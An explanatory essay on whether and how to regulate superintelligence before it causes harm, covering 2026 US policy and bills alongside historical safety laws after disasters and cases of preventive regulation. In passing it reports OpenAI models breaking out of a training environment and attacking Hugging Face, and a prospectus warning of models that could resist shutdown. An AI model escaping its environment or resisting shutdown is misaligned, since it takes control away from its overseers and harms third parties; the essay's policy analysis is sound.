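# Regulating Superintelligence Before It Does Harm, and Who Should Answer for Building It

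## What does it mean to regulate superintelligence before it does harm?

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that outperforms humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built one, but several large companies are trying to, and the people who run some of them say the result could be a catastrophe. Regulating superintelligence before it does harm means putting legal duties on those companies while the catastrophe is still only a prediction. The United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, licenses nuclear power stations but has no federal licence for the most powerful AI systems.

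AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (4 December 2026) collects several of the industry's own warnings. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2025 that he saw a one-in-four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". Elon Musk, who runs xAI, spoke to Fox News in 2023 of "civilization destruction". In the newest statement, *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would rather never build it than give up humanity's control over its own future.

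These are all personal judgements, not measurements. Amodei's one in four is not directly comparable with other insiders' numbers, because they refer to different events. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, according to an article in Common Dreams, a progressive opinion site. A company also benefits from describing its product as immensely powerful, but that motive makes it harder to explain the draft prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale, which Reuters saw. According to a later Common Dreams essay, Anthropic warns investors in it of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that could "resist shutdown". Lawyers fill a prospectus with every risk they can think of, so this is weak evidence of what the company believes, though it does show that they did not find the risk too far-fetched to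 include.

Federal law does little to address such warnings. As of October 2026, the United States had no single, comprehensive federal statute on the development or use of AI, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 sets up a voluntary scheme under which developers may let the government examine certain models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order expressly gives no power to require licences, preclearance or permits, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains. In September the heads of six companies signed an accord with Trump on audits and internal controls. It is also voluntary, although the companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers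 of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The US government can still stop a model, as it did in June. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign staff, and Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of export controls against a specific frontier model on national security grounds (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The department lifted the controls by 30 June, according to a company notice reposted by the blogger Simon Willison (2026).

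So the government has the power but lacks a procedure for using it. Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, a libertarian critique, objects that the executive can penalise an AI company without publishing its reasons. Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the administration's testing framework as, in effect, a licensing system. Officials finalised the framework in August but had still not released it when he wrote in mid-October. An ordinary licence has published criteria, and the applicant can read the decision and usually appeal it. Neither AI developers in the United States nor the public that the licence would protect has any of this.

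### The terms, and how close the thing is

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws often define it by the amount of computation used to train it. The frontier moves quickly, and according to AP, the public knew AI two years ago mainly as a tool for looking things up and making pictures. The developer is the organisation that trains a model, and the deployer is the organisation or person that puts it to use. If a hospital runs its appointment line on a Claude model, the hospital is the deployer and Anthropic is the developer.

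A developer that uses its own model internally is both developer and deployer. This is easy to overlook because people tend to think the danger begins when a product goes on sale. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their training environment during an exercise and attacked Hugging Face, another technology firm. No outside deployer was involved.

Superintelligence is harder to define in a statute than in conversation. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, targets systems that "could exceed human cognitive abilities", a description that, taken alone, would cover a chess program.

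Current AI systems fall short of this definition, but researchers disagree about how far. AP describes frontier models that expertly solve complex, multistep problems without help and write their own internal code. Superintelligence would have to exceed that ability in nearly every field. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September after working at both OpenAI and Anthropic, told CNN that the danger could rise sharply as early as 2027 or 2028, when AI systems become able to do AI research and so build their own successors. He later told Fox News that some in the field expect this within six months. Other researchers think superintelligence is decades away or doubt that current methods will lead to it at all.

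One difficulty is that there is no agreed way to measure a model's intelligence. OpenAI proposes using perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. The company calls perplexity the closest approximation it has to a model's IQ, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports, and has decided to publish its own progress on it. That would at least let outsiders compare one developer's models over time. But skill at predicting text is only indirect evidence of skill at chemistry or hacking, so a legal limit based on perplexity would depend on these skills continuing to rise together.

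### A permit or a lawsuit

The law has two main ways of dealing with a danger. Before construction starts on an apartment block, for example, the owner sends drawings to the city's building office. An official checks them against the building code and can refuse the permit, and inspectors return during construction. This is preventive, or *ex ante*, regulation, which imposes duties that apply before harm occurs. If a balcony collapses five years later anyway, the injured tenants can sue, and a court decides whether the owner, the engineer or the contractor must pay them. This is liability, the legal duty to pay for harm after it has occurred, or *ex post*.

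To prevent a balcony from collapsing, a building office has to know what makes balconies fail and have enough staff to check them. A court can study the wreckage after a collapse, but it needs a claimant, proof of what caused the injury, and a defendant with money. Permits take time and money from every builder, even careful ones, while lawsuits mainly burden those whose balconies fall. Liability can also prevent harm, because a contractor who expects to pay for a collapse has a reason to buy better steel. That incentive weakens once the possible damage exceeds what the contractor could pay.

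The Common Dreams essay on Anthropic's share sale argues that liability insurance, bonds, capital requirements and compensation funds cannot deal with the risk of human extinction. They all assume that money can make up for a loss afterwards, but extinction would leave nobody to compensate. The essay concludes that only licences, independent testing and a legal power to halt the work can address the risk.

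The argument against relying on lawsuits is sound for the worst cases but too strong for others. A firm that suffers a break-in by an AI agent can sue, and a court can put a figure on the damage. Even in the worst cases, the failure of lawsuits doesn't prove that a licensing office would succeed. Building inspectors rely on a code that generations of engineers have corrected, while AI inspectors have much less to go on. Nat Purser, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told AP that oversight gets harder as models get more powerful, because it becomes harder to understand why they do what they do. Her institute still supports compulsory audits, so she offers this difficulty as a reason to start examining models now.

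There is also a shortage of staff. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an AP story in Spanish, América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. The story compares this with the car industry, where a federal agency crash-tests vehicles, publishes the results and sets national safety standards. American carmakers certify for themselves that their cars meet those standards, so they don't need a licence for each new model. A government that wants to act before harm occurs therefore has options between requiring a permit and doing nothing.

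"Before harm" can describe either when a duty applies or when the rule was written. Suppose a city wrote its balcony rules because a balcony fell a decade earlier. The duty is preventive, since every new building must pass a safety check before anyone moves in. But the rule is retrospective regulation, since it responds to harm that had already happened. People who want early action on superintelligence are asking for a rule written before the first disaster, which is less common and leaves regulators without a past disaster to learn from.

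### When to act, what to require, who must answer

Arguments about AI law tend to mix separate questions, such as what to require of developers and who is liable for harm. The draft SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, addresses both. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, set safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates it the strongest of three serious proposals.

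The draft is much weaker on when to act. The Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt work, but most other measures would wait 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, and the change Coxon fears could have happened by then. Someone who shares his forecast could approve of all the duties in the draft and still think they would come too late.

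"When" can also mean the stage in a model's life at which the law begins to apply. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would have the National Security Agency review a model before its first release. The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30, and the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The SAFE draft would start earlier, with tests before a company deploys a model even internally. Only a rule that starts that early would apply to an accident like the one in July.

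The other proposals differ just as widely. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, though it too would let the government block dangerous models. The Sanders bill would ban superintelligence, shut down companies that break the ban, and imprison individual developers for 20 years.

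Company heads who call for regulation have usually answered only part of this question. Amodei asked on 30 November for legislation on risk assessments, independent testing and oversight, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Such a law could still leave open who pays when a model that passed its tests does damage.

Politics may force Congress to settle some of these questions separately. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. They can pass a bill through the House, but they lack the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a presidential veto, and Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. Whatever becomes law will probably need Republican votes or his signature, and a compromise could easily mean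 accepting a weaker duty in exchange for an earlier date.

### Responsible for what?

"Who is responsible?" is ambiguous in a similar way. In the apartment block, the engineer must make sure the balcony holds. If it falls, the owner's insurer may have to pay, though the insurer did nothing wrong. And somebody chose to build a tower on that site, perhaps on a flood plain or over the neighbours' objections.

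Responsibility for preventing harm belongs with whoever can act in time. For AI, that can be a developer who tests a model, a deployer who limits what it can access, or an official with the power to inspect. The law decides who is responsible for paying for harm, and it need not choose whoever is to blame. Those who decide to build superintelligence are responsible for justifying the risk and their right to take it on behalf of others. A company could meet every safety duty and pay every claim and still have to answer for that decision.

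OpenAI's own argument makes it hard to treat this last responsibility as part of the others. Altman and Brockman say that even a perfectly aligned system, one that pursues exactly the aims people intended, could end up beyond human control. If they are right, people would still have to decide whether to build a superintelligence even if it passed every test of its intentions. Altman wrote on the same day that society will soon have to decide "how much smarter than people we are comfortable with AI becoming".

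He has held something like this view for years. In 2023 OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* said the company's first reason for building the technology was that it would lead to a much better world. The post also called for people around the world to set the bounds on AI democratically, but OpenAI admitted that it did not know how to design a mechanism for this, and there is still none. In September 2026, 64% of Americans told AP-NORC pollsters that AI was developing "too fast". OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that month, and Anthropic has since put off pretraining its next one by at least six weeks. Each company made its decision itself and can reverse it.

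The companies usually defend themselves by pointing to their rivals. Coxon describes developers who fear the technology but also fear slowing down, because a competitor or another country would forge ahead. The Common Dreams essay replies that this is an ordinary collective-action problem, the kind that people solve with binding agreements and inspection. It cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and notes that only a small number of factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could monitor them. Both sides may be right about the facts. If no company can safely stop alone, then the governments that could make all of them stop together share responsibility for the decision to build.

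## Why have dangerous technologies usually been regulated only after a disaster?

Congress has passed several of the best-known American safety laws within about two years of a disaster. In four such cases between 1937 and 1986, officials or campaigners already knew that the existing law was weak, but their proposals to strengthen it had stalled. The deaths led Congress to act each time, though the laws it passed would not always have prevented them.

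### Four disasters and the laws that followed

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug that doctors already used safely in tablets and powder. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, then sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". A few simple animal tests or a search of the medical journals would have revealed the danger (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). Seventy-one adults and 34 children died, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

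Selling an untested medicine was legal. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize this one only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no power to recover it. Inspectors found all but about six of the 240 gallons, and those six had caused all the deaths. The company's owner said he did not feel "any responsibility on our part".

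A bill to replace the drug law of 1906 had been before Congress since June 1933. Cavers, who helped draft the first version, describes the delay in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Almost every congressional district had some business that the bill would affect. Newspapers and magazines feared for their advertising revenue and said little about it. The Federal Trade Commission lobbied to keep control of advertising, and apple growers fought limits on lead arsenate, an insecticide that left traces on fruit. The Senate passed a version in May 1935 and the House passed its own in June 1936, but late the next evening the House rejected a compromise on advertising by 190 votes to 70, and the bill died.

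President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which replaced the 1906 law, on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the first reports of deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide. Cavers thought it quite possible that the disaster would have happened even under the earlier bills, which would mainly have given the FDA firmer grounds for seizing the elixir once people were dying. The deaths were "directly responsible" for a new clause requiring companies to satisfy the government that a new drug was safe before selling it.

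That clause faced a hard test in 1960, when the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women in Europe took for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate and was still asking for more in November 1961, when doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. By common estimates, thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, many of whom died in infancy. In the United States, where Merrell had given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for trials, the FDA counted 17 affected births.

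Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices since 1959, and his bill would have limited drug patents and made companies prove that their products worked. Manufacturers fought it, and in June 1962 the Senate Judiciary Committee stripped out much of it. In July the *Washington Post* reported Kelsey's refusal. Congress passed the amendments by October, less than a year after the news from Germany. They required proof that a drug worked but left out Kefauver's limits on patents.

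On 30 June 1956 two airliners that had left Los Angeles three minutes apart collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Both were flying outside the controlled airways, where pilots relied on seeing each other. A controller in Salt Lake City knew that both expected to cross the same line at the same minute and height, but he had no duty to warn them. A committee of airlines, manufacturers and government departments had already planned a remedy in 1948, a single air traffic system for civil and military aircraft. Congress paid for only part of it, and the armed forces went on developing their own navigation equipment.

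After the collision, Congress provided more money for radar and set up a temporary planning board. It did not create an independent agency until two more airliners had collided with military jets, in April and May 1958, killing 61 people in all. Senator Mike Monroney introduced his bill the day after the May collision, and President Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August, almost 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision.

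On the night of 2 December 1984, a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, over the city. The state government eventually attributed 3,787 deaths to the leak, and other estimates exceed 15,000. Union Carbide also made methyl isocyanate at its plant in Institute, West Virginia, where a leak of a different chemical sent about 135 people to hospital the following August.

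Americans who lived near such plants had no general federal right to know what was inside. Unions and local campaigners had sought one for years, and a few states and cities had passed their own laws. Companies objected to the cost and to the exposure of trade secrets. The Carter administration proposed a federal labelling rule for workplaces in January 1981, but the Reagan administration withdrew it within weeks. It later adopted a narrower rule that covered factory workers but not people living nearby. After Bhopal, Congress attached a right-to-know law to its renewal of Superfund, the programme for cleaning up toxic waste. Reagan signed it on 17 October 1986, 22 months after the leak.

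Congress acted after the thalidomide and Bhopal disasters, even though most of thalidomide's victims and all of Bhopal's lived outside the United States. A government can therefore learn from another country's disaster, although Kelsey's story and the leak at Institute, West Virginia, also gave Congress an American reason to care.

### How a disaster gets a stalled proposal moving

In his influential *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that problems, proposals and political moods develop largely apart from one another. Specialists spend years refining their solutions while legislators think about other things. Occasionally an event makes a problem urgent while the politics are favourable, and a "policy window" opens. It soon closes, so legislators use whatever proposal is ready.

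Kingdon's account gives a reason for caution when it turns out that somebody had proposed the remedy years before a disaster. Specialists write proposals for all sorts of dangers, including many that never materialise. An old bill proves that the danger was foreseeable, but not that Congress should have picked that bill out of hundreds.

Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), called the events that open such windows focusing events. They are sudden and fairly rare, they visibly harm a particular place or group, and the public learns of them at about the same time as officials do. The timing matters because an industry can usually keep a technical dispute within a committee, but not once the dispute is in the news.

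Suddenness helps explain why some deaths do more than others to bring about regulation. When the FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, called for a new law in 1937, he reminded the public of dinitrophenol, a drug that had been killing and blinding people for several years, and of deaths from cinchophen, a rheumatism remedy, and from radium preparations. None of these had been enough to get the 1933 bill passed. The deaths came a few at a time, while those from Elixir Sulfanilamide came within a span of about two months.

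Before a disaster, the opponents of a safety rule usually have the stronger incentive to organise. Suppose a rule would cost ten companies $10 million each and be worth $2 a year to each of 100 million people. The public would gain $200 million in the first year, twice what the companies would pay. Yet each company has good reason to hire a lobbyist, and hardly anyone will spend an afternoon writing to Congress over $2. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in 1980 that such rules pass only when an energetic official or campaigner rouses the public, often with the help of a scandal.

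Cavers's account fits this pattern and adds that the drug and food industries were spread so widely that supporters of the bill could not play one region against another. One trade body claimed 40,000 members, most of them retail druggists. Opponents held back from crushing the bill because they feared losing their customers' goodwill, and aimed instead for a weak law that the public would accept as a strong one.

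Legislators also have little time. In 1933 the drug bill competed with the emergency programmes of the New Deal, and Roosevelt never made it a high priority. The House debated the 1936 version for forty minutes. Five months after the Act passed, consumer organisations were still asking the FDA what had become of the bill.

The burden of proof favours products already on sale. Before 1938, when the FDA tried to keep contaminated apples off the market, it had to persuade a jury that a barely measurable trace of lead or arsenic was dangerous. The agency also prosecuted the maker of Banbar, a useless weed extract that diabetics took instead of insulin. It presented patients' grateful letters beside their death certificates, but the court acquitted the maker.

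The 1938 Act shifted the burden of proof to companies for new drugs but left it largely on the government for false claims. The comparison is useful because the same agency enforced both provisions. It could hold a new drug back until the company produced evidence, but it struggled for years against false claims, according to Milbank Memorial Fund's *Deja Vu FDA*, largely because it could not easily answer individual patients' stories. Carpenter (2007) points out in *Reputation and Power*, a history of the FDA, that very few government agencies can keep a product from reaching the market.

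Regulating a product gets harder as it spreads. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the legal scholar Parson describes regulation as often stuck in "catch-up mode." The benefits of an innovation are immediate and go to identifiable people, while the harms tend to come later and be spread more widely. By the time officials can demonstrate the harm, companies, workers and customers all depend on the product. This is half of Collingridge's dilemma, and the other half is that officials know too little when a technology is new.

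### How much the disaster explains

In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, Carpenter and Sin (2007) objected that the idea that disasters cause regulation was so widely accepted that almost nobody had tested it against the evidence. In this "tragedy" story, a dramatic event angers the public, and the outcry forces politicians to act. Carpenter and Sin treat it as a rival to capture theory, which holds that industries bend regulation to their own advantage. They studied the classic example of the tragedy story, the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

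Carpenter later argued that the FDA and its allies in Congress were the main force behind the drug laws of both 1938 and 1962. Asterisk's *Reputation FDA's Version*, a review of his book by a former FDA employee, summarises his argument. At first the press largely ignored the elixir deaths because most of the victims were Black men. Public sympathy grew only after a report, written with the Agriculture Department's help, drew attention to the death of a young white girl. In 1962 Kefauver's subcommittee leaked the Kelsey story to the *Post* while his bill was failing. On this view, the effect of a disaster depends on whether a capable agency is ready to use it.

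FDLI's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug* (2018) gives the more traditional account, that a drug crisis pushed the bill into law, and suggests it might not have passed without public support. Cavers, who was there, seldom saw reason to doubt that some law would pass. He thought the fight was always over how strong it would be.

His chronology lets us separate the two effects. If the elixir had created a general demand for reform, the whole bill should have grown stronger after October 1937, but the FDA's supporters kept losing. In January 1938 the House voted to leave drug advertising with the Federal Trade Commission, and the Senate agreed in March. In June the House passed a version that would have let any federal district court suspend an FDA regulation, which pleased the apple growers. Negotiators softened that provision only after protests, many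 of them from consumer groups. Yet the Senate passed its separate bill on new drugs without any debate. The elixir therefore explains the new-drug clause well, but little of the rest of the Act. Women's organisations, which had lobbied throughout the five years, probably deserve more of the credit for the rest.

Comparative evidence also suggests that no simple rule links disasters to regulation. *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) presents ten case studies of oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in industrialised democracies. Governments' responses ranged from tighter standards to cosmetic changes that disguised inaction. The concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, tentatively lists mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as crises that led to no significant regulatory change. It also names the Acid Rain Program of 1990 as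 a regulatory change without a preceding crisis.

Even those examples depend on what counts as significant. Congress reorganised federal emergency management a year after Katrina, and in 2022 it passed a modest gun law after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. The volume can't show how often disasters lead to new rules, because its editors wanted to study how rules change and deliberately chose cases where some change had followed. A study of whether rules change would also have to include forgotten disasters.

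The elixir disaster and mass shootings drew similar attention, but differences between the cases suggest that drug regulation met less resistance. Chemists identified the poison in the elixir within days, and the new-drug clause spared medicines that experts already recognised as safe, so most existing businesses had little to lose from it. After a mass shooting, the two parties disagree about the cause, and any serious restriction affects millions of gun owners who are already organised.

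### Fitting the last accident

A legislature that responds to a disaster tends to write a rule against that disaster. The elixir was poisonous, so the 1938 Act made companies show that new drugs were safe, but not that they worked. Cavers had already seen that an ineffective drug could also kill, because a diabetic who took harmless Banbar instead of insulin would die. Congress did not require proof that drugs worked until 1962.

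Critics say that Congress was responding to the wrong accident when it passed the 1962 drug amendments. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, quoting an article by Hooper and Henderson, observes that thalidomide worked as a sedative. The problem was safety, which the FDA had had the power to consider since 1938. The criticism is fair when applied to the clause on whether drugs work, which came out of Kefauver's inquiry into prices, but less fair to the rest of the amendments, which dealt with two other problems. Until then, a new drug could go on sale automatically if the FDA failed to object before a deadline, and Kelsey had to keep resetting that deadline. The hearings and debates also revealed that patients in drug trials did not always know they were part of an experiment, as Edgar and Rothman recount in *New Rules for New Drugs*.

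The right-to-know law of 1986 was a partial response to Bhopal. It made companies report the hazardous chemicals they held and released, and made local officials plan for emergencies, but it did not require companies to make their plants safer. Congress did not order federal rules on preventing chemical accidents until 1990.

Disasters can also distort how officials use their powers afterwards. Edgar and Rothman argue that the FDA had every incentive to avoid approving a harmful drug, even if that meant keeping an effective one off the market for longer. The victims of a bad approval can be named and appear before congressional committees, but patients who die waiting for a delayed drug are much harder to identify, and their deaths rarely lead to new laws.

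Regulators who act late know what went wrong. In Parson's assessment, most of the major successes in managing environmental and safety risks over four decades involved familiar causes, even where the technology was new. Civil aviation has also become extraordinarily safe, although its causes of failure are more complex. Its engineers and regulators track minor failures as well as crashes, and can pass on what they learn because the equipment is highly standardised. Balleisen and colleagues recommend permanent expert bodies to investigate crises in other fields, so that reformers do not have to rely on whichever explanation was most popular at the time. Parson counts regulation that catches up later as a success only where the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible.

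Some rules written after a disaster also protect against different dangers. Congress responded to the elixir deaths by requiring evidence of safety for every new drug, so Kelsey could hold back thalidomide over gaps in the evidence without knowing that it caused birth defects. Nobody, including Merrell, knew this when the company applied to sell the drug, according to Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, which disputes the FDA's reputation for foresight. If Congress had only banned diethylene glycol, Merrell could have put thalidomide on sale in 1960.

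## When have governments acted before the harm, and what made it possible?

Governments have occasionally set safety rules before a disaster. Congress required a licence for private nuclear power stations before the United States had any. American biologists and their main funder restricted genetic engineering before it had made anyone ill, and a treaty banned blinding lasers before any army was known to have used them in battle. The 1987 treaty on the ozone layer is a partial case, because scientists had already measured the damage.

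### A licence that came before the industry

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 a year after Hiroshima, giving the government a near-monopoly of atomic technology under a new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The Act did not license civilian reactors, but a second Act, in 1954, let private companies build them, provided that each reactor had a licence. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes the change mainly to the Cold War, as officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in civilian nuclear power.

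This order of events made early regulation much easier. The 1954 Act relaxed a prohibition, so companies gained from it even though they needed a licence, whereas the food and drug companies of the 1930s mostly stood to lose from reform.

No civilian power station had failed, but there was already evidence of the danger. The atomic bombs had shown what radiation does to people, and in 1952 an experimental reactor at Chalk River, in Canada, had partly melted. A General Electric manager told Congress in 1954 that accidents were possible however careful the industry was. Engineers did not yet know how well reactor steel would withstand radiation, or how to limit people's exposure after a large accident.

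Licensing had two steps. A company first needed a construction permit, which required "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run without undue risk to the public. The AEC then checked the finished plant again before letting the company load fuel. Reactor designs varied too much for general standards, so officials judged each application separately, with advice from a committee of outside experts.

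Congress had weakened the AEC's oversight by telling it to promote nuclear power as well as police it. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an advanced reactor, a fast breeder, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The expert committee reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could operate there without danger to the public. While AEC staff were still reviewing the application, the chairman revealed that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The commissioners approved the permit three to one, on condition that the company settle the safety questions before the plant opened. They refused to show the committee's report to the governor of Michigan. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the reactor's fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

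Congress responded to the quarrel in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which made the committee's reports public, required a hearing on every reactor, and insured the industry against claims after an accident. But the AEC still found it hard to put safety first. In tests on a small model in 1970 and 1971, about 90% of the emergency cooling water ran out through the same break that had caused the leak, which suggested that the water might never reach an overheating core. The result was not conclusive, because the model differed a great deal from a real reactor, but the AEC tried to keep it from the public and from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. In 1974 Congress split the AEC and gave licensing to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025).

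Judged by deaths, the licensing system has a good record. The worst accident at an American nuclear power station, at Three Mile Island in 1979, exposed the public to so little radiation that *Social Control of Technological Risks* projects zero deaths. Licensing probably deserves some of the credit. Part of the core melted, but the containment building, which the AEC had long treated as the last line of defence, kept in most of the radioactive material. Chernobyl had no comparable building. Parson still cautions that a few decades may be too short to judge a system whose worst failures are very rare.

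It is harder to tell how much regulation slowed the building of nuclear reactors. Between 1954 and 1978 the US government authorised 133 reactors that companies went on to complete, according to President Trump's executive order (Federal Register, 2025). Only two that began construction after 1978 have entered commercial operation. The White House blames an "overly risk-averse culture" in *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). That is a political argument, and it leaves out that utilities were already cancelling orders in the mid-1970s, when growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became expensive.

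Licensing did get slower, though. The average construction permit review took about a year in 1965 and more than 18 months by 1970. By then, the AEC's caseload had grown by about 600% and its regulatory staff by about 50%. Delay can also kill people if utilities burn coal instead. Parson cites an estimate that pollution from coal power stations caused 13,200 deaths in the United States in 2010.

The Trump order set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors, according to Power Magazine. New hearing rules impose matching deadlines on cases opened from 3 December 2026, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Meanwhile, the NRC is losing senior staff, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, so it may have too few people for its work, as the AEC did in the 1960s.

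### Biologists who paused their own experiments

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms, until somebody had assessed the danger. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write guidelines.

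In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA research. They had no evidence of harm, and other experts thought the fears unfounded. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines based on this principle in June 1976. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside them, and a few experiments were banned.

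The guidelines bound only institutions that took federal research money. Companies followed them voluntarily, and Congress debated bills that would have covered everyone but passed none. Still, a funder can punish violations by withdrawing money. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's approval, and the NIH withdrew some of his funding.

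Researchers largely kept to the guidelines and no epidemic followed, but there is little reason to credit the guidelines for that, and nobody can identify a person they saved. Later experiments suggested that the risk had been much smaller than Berg and his colleagues feared. NIH scientists found, for example, that a mouse tumour virus was far less infectious when its DNA was inside laboratory bacteria than on its own. Parson allows for a less comfortable interpretation, in which scientists knew so little that their risk assessment was closer to a ritual, and going ahead was a gamble that happened to turn out well.

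The NIH guidelines also placed a fairly small burden on research. Some researchers lost months or had to pay for safer laboratories, but the NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, and in 1982 the FDA approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

Parson argues that research is unusually easy to control even when its risks are poorly understood. Public agencies pay for much of it, and researchers belong to small networks where most people know one another. The organisers of the Asilomar conference also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda. This helped the scientists agree, but it left out the dangers that depended on how other people might later choose to use recombinant DNA.

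### A weapon that armies could do without

Soldiers and laboratory workers had learned from accidents that a laser can burn the retina. By the 1980s several armies were developing lasers to use against sensors, and some of these could also blind people. Sweden and Switzerland raised the idea of a ban at an international Red Cross conference in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, then spent several years consulting eye specialists, lawyers and military experts. The United States resisted a ban until September 1995, when the Defense Department changed its policy a few weeks before a treaty conference in Vienna.

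The protocol that states adopted there in October forbids them to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies may still use lasers to find targets, damage optical equipment or dazzle people temporarily, and they do not break the protocol if such a laser blinds somebody by accident. The protocol does not expressly ban making the weapons, and it provides for no inspectors.

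More than 100 states have joined the 1995 protocol banning blinding laser weapons, and there is no confirmed case of an army using one in war. The case for crediting the protocol with preventing harm is stronger than the case for crediting the NIH guidelines, because the weapons already existed. The US Army cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that autumn, and a Chinese state company had been advertising a portable one.

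Armies gave up little when states banned blinding lasers, because an army that can aim a laser at somebody's eyes usually has other ways to stop him. Similarly, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit, where they had little advantage over missiles on the ground. States began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, under the same convention as blinding lasers, and still had no treaty ten years later. Autonomous weapons could offer a much larger military advantage, and an inspector could not easily tell from the outside whether a drone chooses its own targets.

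### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. They called for a ban. By the end of the decade the United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway had restricted CFC sprays based on the theory, before anybody had measured a clear loss of ozone.

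Most other countries did not follow. Parson puts ozone among the difficult cases because scientists had only recently discovered how CFCs did harm, and the products were already on sale everywhere. Honest scientific doubts therefore mixed with objections from companies protecting their sales. In March 1985 governments signed a convention that committed them to research and cooperation but not to cuts. Two months later British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third.

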